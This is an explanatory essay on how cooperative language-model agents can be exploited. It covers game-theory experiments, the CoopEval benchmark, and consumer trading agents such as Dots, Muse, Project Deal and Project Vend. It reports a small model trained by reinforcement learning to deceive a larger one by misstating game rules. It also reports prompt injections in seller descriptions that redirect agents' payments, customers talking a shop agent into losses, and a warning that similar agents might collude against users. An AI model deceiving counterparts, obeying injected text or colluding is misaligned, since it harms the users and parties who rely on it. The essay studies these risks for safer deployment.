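The frozen network lost to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, which is a harder test than playing a constant defector. The ARCTIC experiments included no opponent trained this way. Piche and colleagues ran this test on two kinds of agent in Trust-and-Split. One was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. They trained the small Qwen model against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between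 them kept growing.

One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for less. The larger model accepted this. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result. More reasoning effort or a newer model might well defeat this trick.

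New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier found that, in Coins, a new learner also learned to cooperate when paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, whereas learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it. These results concern whether a co-player can gain by abandoning cooperation.

A failed attempt to exploit an agent shows only that one particular search found no weakness. Foerster and colleagues, for example, tried to exploit LOLA with a more sophisticated version of itself, which averaged −1.17, less than the −1.04 that two LOLA agents got against each other. They warned that a broader search might succeed. Lu and colleagues later trained their shaper against LOLA with two search methods. When they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both sides averaged about −1.03 and LOLA still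 looked safe. When they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidates, the shaper got −0.73 and LOLA got −2.09, below its security level.

Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma has been proven robust against every possible opponent. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that reads free-form messages, and Piche and colleagues say they tested robustness by experiment, without a worst-case guarantee. The impossibility results for learning rules also mean that no amount of reinforcement learning can prepare an agent for every partner.

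In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a system to discover a learning rule that, once deployed, needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observes. The rule ranked first on average in a tournament of five games against established shaping methods. Because high average payoffs don't establish robustness, Lee and colleagues add six rounds in which they train an exploiter against the current rule, add it to the pool of training partners and improve the rule against the larger pool. The exploiters can see the agent's current strategy and choose their own after the agent has updated, an advantage that few real partners would have.

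## Experiments with language models under different rules

The operator of a marketplace for purchasing agents can choose the rules under which the agents meet, even though it can't retrain the agents that companies send. CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares such rules by having the same language models play the same games under each one. With no added rule, the models nearly always defected. Contracts and mediators brought them most of the way to full cooperation, while records of past behaviour helped much less.

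### Four dilemmas and six models

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counts as two models because it played with and without reasoning. All date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point to keep or put into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets 2 more than that price,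 and the other gets 2 less than it. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, and in equilibrium both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

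To combine the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In all four games, 0 is also each player's security level.

Under the repetition rule, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. Under the reputation rule, partners change every round. In the simpler version, a player sees its new partner's recent games. In the fuller version, it also sees the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, each model proposes a mediator or contract, the players vote, and each then decides whether to use the winning proposal.

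| Rule | Average, all models equally common | Average after selection | Lowest-scoring model | Models below the security level in at least one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | GPT-4o, −0.13 | 1 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | GPT-4o, 0.50 | 0 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.32 | – | Gemini without reasoning, 0.20 | 2 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.23 | – | Gemini without reasoning, 0.09 | 3 |
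| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | GPT-4o, 0.24 | 0 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | GPT-4o, 0.45 | 1 |

### What selection among six models can test

The third column comes from replicator dynamics, a calculation in which models that earn more than average become more common at each step and models that earn less become rarer. The calculation needs a payoff for every combination of models, and these aren't available under reputation because partners keep changing.

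Without an added rule, selection eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with each other, and the average rises almost to 1. Under these three rules, a company that cared only about its own earnings and copied the most successful model would therefore end up with a cooperative one.

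This is good evidence that cooperation under these rules can survive selfish selection among the six models. But the experiment doesn't test whether cooperation survives purpose-built exploiters. Replicator dynamics only changes how common the existing models are, so no new strategy can enter, and nobody had trained any of the six to beat the others. In the evolutionary simulations described earlier, where cooperation kept collapsing, new strategies entered constantly. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

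In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) come closer to such a test. They put 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 in a simulated market with three goods. Each agent can make only one good. It loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. An agent that makes two units and trades them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore nets 4 per round. Agents can also accept a trade and then keep their own goods.

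Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds while raising the number of hostile agents in steps from 0 to 16, and mediation did best. They then replaced the simple hostile agents with language models and revised the attackers' instructions through six versions. The most effective attack cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but trade continued.

By their definition, a rule is robust if honest agents' average earnings stay positive. An agent that makes nothing gets 0, so this applies the security standard to the group's average, and an individual honest agent could still lose. The attackers also followed written instructions, whereas the small Qwen model in the previous section used reinforcement learning to find a trick that worked on a much larger model. Nobody has yet reported an attack of that kind on CoopEval's rules.

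### Why equally sound rules gave such different results

Tewolde and colleagues' theorem on mediators, contracts and repetition also applies to reputation if players see the fuller record. But it doesn't imply that a language model will find the cooperative equilibrium. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the rules differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and use that to make a good decision.

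Players need little reasoning to cooperate under a good contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Because players vote on the proposals, one good contract can be enough for everyone. Mediation requires slightly more reasoning, because a player has to see that delegating its decision is in its interest. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that one action was always better but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

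Repetition leaves players to work out a strategy for themselves. It scored 0.59 overall, but results varied widely between games. The models captured 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In those last two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is simple or appears often in their training data.

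The ranking also depends on how the researchers set up each rule. Mediation and contracts included a vote on a single proposal, but reputation gave the models no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. Tewolde calls the results a starting point rather than a verdict on each kind of rule.

### Contracts raised the average but exposed one model

Contracts produced the highest average, but they were not the safest rule. Claude scored 0.86 under mediation and 0.56 under contracts. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, though it could have secured 1 by rejecting every contract and keeping its point. Qwen averaged 1.78 in the same game, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average is very uncertain, at plus or minus 0.62, but it points to a real difference between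 the rules, which is that a contract, unlike a mediator, can leave a player with less than any outcome of the original game would.

Claude's losses shrank as selection made GPT-4o and Qwen rarer. In one simulation of this game, Qwen began as the second-best model and finished as the second-worst. This does little to help a company whose agent signs bad contracts today, because its losses shrink only after other companies have replaced their agents.

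Unequal positions make good contracts harder to write. In the trust game, where the two roles differ, 83% of Claude's proposals made cooperation stable, compared with half to two-thirds of the other models' proposals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also finds that language models bargain poorly when the parties' positions are unequal.

### Why more history made reputation work worse

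A record of past games should help a player tell cooperators from defectors. The simpler record doesn't show what a defector's partner had done before, so a player can't tell whether the defector was responding to a known cheat. The fuller record includes the partner's history, and the equilibrium that Tewolde and colleagues construct for reputation relies on it. In practice, the fuller record lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23.

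The models' reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong under reputation. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations, more than under any other rule. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A good record therefore didn't help a player, so the models had no reason to build one.

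Additional tests in the prisoner's dilemma support the same conclusion. When the fuller record covered three rounds, the models captured 36% of the possible gain. Cutting it to two rounds raised this to 54%, but extending it to four also raised it, to 41%, so the share doesn't consistently fall as the record gets longer. In repeated games with a fixed partner, the length of the record made little difference over this range.

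Much longer records can also damage cooperation between fixed partners. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven smaller models play four games for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. More history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds and in 21% when shown the last 80. An occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both stay on the record for many rounds. A model that mostly follows the pattern in that record then keeps defecting.

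Liu and colleagues tested whether the record's content mattered apart from its length by replacing the real history with invented cooperation while keeping the prompt equally long. Cooperation largely recovered. Training one model on examples of reasoning about future rounds also raised its cooperation, by 15 to 79 percentage points with the longest record. Because these experiments used fixed partners, they suggest but do not prove why reputation failed. They also suggest that an exploiter who could falsify the record might win such models' cooperation.

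### Models that were too trusting

The models in CoopEval defect unless the rules give them a reason to cooperate. Earlier models showed the opposite weakness in *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy, where seven countries negotiate and fight over supply centres. In this version, a country earns points each year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. All the countries can do well by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

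GPT-4 did best when all seven players were copies of the same model, mostly because the countries disarmed together. Mukobi and colleagues then built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until the others had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. After that, it used a program trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary Diplomacy to seize supply centres. Once it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed and collected points.

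A single exploiter gained more this way than by continuing to cooperate, so the models failed the incentive standard. When there were two exploiters, each gained less because they had to share what they captured. The victims left plausible attacks undefended and kept attributing peaceful motives to a country that was invading its neighbours. The size of the gain is uncertain because there was only one game for each choice of exploiters. Instructing a language model to exploit the others had worked much less well, so a test that used only instructions would have made the models look safer than they were.

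### Large groups without added rules

CoopEval's games have two or three players, and a cooperator in such a small group can easily respond to a defector. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study groups of up to 256. They asked three models to write strategies that were either selfish or concerned for the group, and then to turn them into code. In one set of simulations, 512 users ran these strategies over 20-round games and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

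The table shows where these populations ended up, with 0% as the lowest possible total payoff and 100% as the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Group size directly changes the incentives. In this public goods game, the pool doubles, so a player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 of it in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also sometimes made up entirely of cooperators by chance, which almost never happens in a group of 64. Those cooperators then earn enough for others to copy them.

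Selection favours whatever the rules reward, so it raised cooperation in CoopEval but destroyed it in this simulation. Repetition alone was enough to sustain cooperation in pairs and trios of models, but not in large anonymous groups, where nobody can punish a particular defector. Users in the simulation also couldn't communicate, make contracts or change strategy during a game, so Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

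### Cooperation between similar models

Many deployed agents run on the same few models, which suggests another basis for cooperation. If two agents nearly always decide alike, each can expect the other to match its choice. Suppose both plan to cooperate in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, and one considers defecting. If it thinks its partner would make the same switch with probability b, its expected payoff from defecting is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3. When b is above 1/2, this is less than the 2 it would get from cooperating. The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

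Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and never at 100%.

When the researchers calculated similarity scores from the models' real answers to questions on morality or personality, pairs captured about 72% of the possible gain, slightly more than mediation had achieved in CoopEval. But the models paid little attention to where a score came from. When the researchers said it came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models that judged similarity for themselves often rated a partner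 as very similar even when its answers to difficult exam questions differed considerably from their own.

A similarity score doesn't bind anyone, unlike a program that checks its partner's code. A defector with a forged score could get 3 from a trusting model and leave it with 0, which is exploitation in all four senses. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify, and add that similar agents might collude against their users or other people.

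### Do toy games tell us anything about real conduct?

Critics of this kind of research argue that cooperation in a simple game is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in the real world. Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices, classic games appear in its training data, and it may recognise that it is being tested. More complicated scenarios avoid some of these problems but make it hard to tell a willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Worse, a model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goal, in which case more capable successors will behave differently.

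GPT-4o in CoopEval illustrates the last problem. It cooperated about half the time without any added rule, but some of its explanations show that it was randomising, not trying to cooperate. Anyone who saw only its choices could have mistaken this for goodwill. CoopEval removes the games' names and labels the actions with neutral codes, which makes the games harder to recognise, but models may still recognise them.

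The critics propose studying the properties of agents instead. Researchers would measure, for example, whether an agent keeps commitments even when breaking them would benefit it, correctly judges whom to trust, or protects itself against partners who try to exploit it. Separate experiments would test how each property affects outcomes when agents interact. Researchers can test a property in many settings, so the results depend less on the wording of any one game. The approach could fail if researchers define the properties badly or overlook an important one. Its supporters would still use simulated games to check their predictions.

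But measuring agents' properties doesn't tell a marketplace operator which rules to adopt, and the operator has little control over the agents anyway. A benchmark like CoopEval can at least show that a rule fails in practice despite a proof that it can work. If models can't use reputation to sustain cooperation in a game with two actions, there is little reason to expect them to do so in a real market. Success in a simple game is weaker evidence, because real markets add difficulties. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, for instance, that such comparisons of mechanisms mostly ignore their costs. Tewolde proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each rule, listing what it requires, what theory guarantees, how the tested version worked and which safety failures researchers observed.

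## Agents in use: what has been observed and what follows for deployment

Language models already act in real markets, where a bad deal costs somebody money. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can, for example, look for a better deal when an internet bill goes up, or notice that a television the user just bought now costs $300 less and request a refund once the user approves.

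Meta launched a rival called Muse in September and says it can negotiate for its users (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

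OpenAI and Meta both ask users to confirm important steps. When one of OpenAI's Dots pays through ChatGPT Wallet, the user checks the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The wallet is now available to $20 subscribers in the US, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category and time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Meta's Muse has a separate system called Sentinel that allows low-risk tasks and asks the user before consequential ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*).

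Approval helps to protect a user's security level, but it does little to secure a fair share. A user can refuse to pay $240 for a coffee machine if that is more than they want to spend, but they can't see that the seller would have accepted $200.

### Agents that traded for their users

The best evidence on that second kind of loss comes from a trial at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in an office marketplace, where agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that the employees then met to exchange the goods.

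Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Opus 4.5 that the others used. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

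People with Haiku agents got less than a fair share from their trades, and the people they traded with gained the difference. Even so, someone who gets $38 for an unwanted bicycle may still be better off than with no deal. The cause was the agents' weaker bargaining, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially adversarial. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, but a trial with 69 colleagues could easily miss a small effect.

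The people who lost out didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This matters for consumer agents because OpenAI now routes some of a Dot's tasks to cheaper models, according to Forlini. We don't know whether those models bargain worse, but Anthropic's trial suggests that users wouldn't notice if they did.

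One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned, though nobody had exploited him. The agent was working only from a short interview, and nothing required it to check with him before buying.

### A simulated market with dishonest sellers

Researchers at Microsoft built a larger market of invented customers and businesses. In the version described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want two dishes from a restaurant with parking. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who pays that price gains $20 from a suitable restaurant and loses $20 at one without parking.

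The better models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. When a list of ordinary search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These losses occurred because the models chose badly. A business still got paid for each bad order, but it hadn't necessarily done anything to cause the mistake.

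The agents also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. A strategic seller could therefore win orders by replying faster instead of charging less. A customer who overpays for a suitable order gets less than a fair share, and one who accepts an unsuitable order ends up below the security level of 0. Requiring an agent to collect several offers before it pays might help and would be easy to test.

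In other experiments, one business in each group added false claims to its description, such as invented awards, fake reviews or warnings of food poisoning at its competitors. Some descriptions contained prompt injections, text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. Honest competitors lost those sales, but the customers' losses are less clear, because a restaurant that lies about its awards may still serve the dishes they want.

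These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the stronger ones already resisted most of the deception, so current agents may do better. But the market was easier than a real one in that neither side learned from past dealings, as Bansal and colleagues point out. No seller could try a false claim, see it fail and improve it.

### A shop that customers talked into losses

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month, which gave customers time to experiment with it. The model lost money by selling below cost and giving discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

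A sale below cost is exploitation in all four senses. The shop would have done better to refuse, the customer did better than the shop, pushing for a giveaway gained the customer more than dealing fairly, and no impartial principle would give one side all the gain and the other a loss. The customers succeeded through simple persuasion because the agent was too accommodating.

Newer models and a more elaborate setup later made the business profitable, and it added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the agent could still be manipulated. An overall profit can hide a good deal of exploitation if enough ordinary customers pay full price. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), puts the losses from trials in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000.

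### How deployment differs from the models

Unlike a player in a game-theory model, a consumer agent can run in millions of copies, which makes its weaknesses unusually easy for exploiters to find. Muse has a free tier, so a dishonest seller could open an account, haggle with its own copy until a trick works, and then use that trick on other users' copies. A trick that adds $2 to a $200 purchase would be hard for a user to notice, but over a million purchases it would bring in $2 million. The small model trained by Piche and colleagues learned to exploit a larger one by similar trial and error.

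Tests before release can't settle how an agent will fare in use, because the people and programs it meets will change. Trivedi and colleagues argue that others observe a deployed system and adapt to it, and that the harder it exploits patterns in past data, the faster those patterns disappear. Having many copies of an agent can also help with defence, because a provider that spots a trick in a few accounts can protect all its users at once, but only if it compares their records. Muse keeps each user's agent and data in a separate virtual machine, which is good for privacy but makes that comparison harder.

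The models of repeated play also assume that a player can recognise a co-player who cheated before. But a seller can often return under a new name, like the bidder who registers twice in an auction. Many purchases also happen only once or very rarely. Someone who buys a mattress every ten years can't deter a dishonest seller by threatening to buy the next one elsewhere.

The provider is in a different position, because its agents may visit the same shop thousands of times a day. If they shared records, a shop that cheated one user could lose the business of all the others, and a series of single purchases would become a repeated game. Whether a provider would use this power for its users depends partly on how it makes money. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov, so it would earn something even when the user got a poor price. Sellers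 can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has announced restrictions on agents, as Steele notes.

Finally, the agent risks its user's money. A policy that gains $9 per purchase on average may suit a provider with millions of users, but not a user who loses $200.

### What it costs to trust a stranger

No study has tested how consumer agents should open with strangers, so the calculation below and the choices that follow from it are inferences.

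Suppose an item costs $220 at a shop the agent knows, and $200 from a stranger who wants payment in advance. An honest stranger saves the user $20, and the user can expect to come back for a certain number of further purchases that each save another $20. An exploiter keeps the $200 and delivers nothing, and the agent never deals with it again. If a share x of strangers are exploiters and an honest one leads to r repeat purchases on average, the expected gain from trusting a stranger is

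20(1 − x)(1 + r) − 200x.

This is positive as long as x is below (1 + r)/(11 + r).

| Expected repeat purchases | Gain if 5% are exploiters | Gain if 10% are exploiters | Gain if 30% are exploiters | Break-even share of exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9 | −$2 | −$46 | 9% |
| 4 | $85 | $70 | $10 | 33% |
| 9 | $180 | $160 | $80 | 50% |

For a single purchase, the agent should trust strangers only if more than 10 in 11 are honest. With nine repeat purchases, it should trust them if at least half are honest.

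An agent therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how many strangers are exploiters. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists exploitability among the properties researchers should measure, and notes that it may depend heavily on what an agent assumes about unfamiliar partners. The agent's own policy can also make its estimate out of date. If millions of agents start paying strangers in advance because only 5% are dishonest, they give more dishonest strangers a reason to enter the market. Once the dishonest share passes 9%, single purchases lose money on average.

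### Choices for deployers

A deployer can make the first purchase smaller. Suppose the agent first spends $20 to save $2, and moves to full-size purchases if the goods arrive. With four repeat purchases expected, the expected gain rises from $10 to about $51 if 30% of sellers are exploiters. If only 5% are, it falls from $85 to about $77, because the user forgoes most of the first saving. A small first purchase gives the agent a little evidence about the seller before the user risks much, but it doesn't help someone who wants to buy only once.

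It also fails against a patient exploiter, who delivers the $20 order and keeps the next $200. If all exploiters do this, the expected gain in the 30% case is −$2, and the agent would have done better to start at full size. The risk-capital rule avoids the problem by letting stakes grow only as fast as past gains. Here they would grow slowly, because the saving is only a tenth of the amount at risk. An agent that starts with $20 of risk capital and adds every saving to it would make its first full $200 purchase on the 26th order. Few shoppers buy from one seller that often, so the rule suits companies with long supply relationships much better than it suits consumers.

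A limit on losses per counterpart works even for single purchases and gives the user a known worst case, which the safety guarantees in earlier sections assume. With a limit of $50, the agent would have to decline the $200 offer. If 5% of sellers are exploiters, it would forgo an expected $9 on a single purchase or $85 with four repeats. An exploiter using four names could still take $200, so the agent also needs a limit for all new sellers together. The provider should add up the losses each seller causes across all users, or it will miss a seller who takes $2 from each of a million users.

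Reciprocity requires agents to recognize one another, which verified identities and records make possible. If checking sellers cuts the share of exploiters from 10% to 5%, a single purchase from a stranger goes from an expected loss of $2 to an expected gain of $9, so the check is worth up to $11. Some of the burden falls on honest newcomers and on private sellers who can't or won't prove who they are. Records also help only if the agent reading them can use them. The models in CoopEval used theirs poorly, so a fixed rule for interpreting records may be safer than relying on the agent's judgement.

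Enforceable terms can make payment conditional on delivery. A trusted third party might hold the $200 until the goods arrive, or the card issuer might refund it afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that purchases keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. If users recover 80% of what exploiters take, the loss falls from $200 to $40, and a single purchase is worthwhile if no more than a third of strangers are dishonest. The user misses out on deals with sellers who need the money first and deals where quality is hard to prove. A $10 fee would halve the saving. Dishonest buyers can also exploit the terms by claiming that goods never arrived. Standard terms are probably better than those agents negotiate themselves, given how badly Claude sometimes did with contracts in CoopEval.

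None of these choices would have helped the people with Haiku agents, because their trading partners delivered what they had agreed to. They lacked a standard for dividing the gain. A deployer could publish one in advance, but would have to choose it carefully. In the bicycle sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. If buyers knew that the seller's agent always did this, they would open at $35 and pay $55. A rule based on recent prices for similar goods would be harder to manipulate. It would also make haggling skill matter less, so having a cheaper model would put a user at less of a disadvantage.

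An agent that follows a published standard forgoes the better prices that a strong bargainer might have won, and for some unusual goods it has no recent prices to use. The standard can also block deals that both sides want when the seller's agent follows a different one. According to Osmonbekov, Meta is developing a protocol with Shopify and Walmart for consumers' agents to deal with businesses' agents. That protocol would be a natural place for each side to list the standards it accepts before either names a price.
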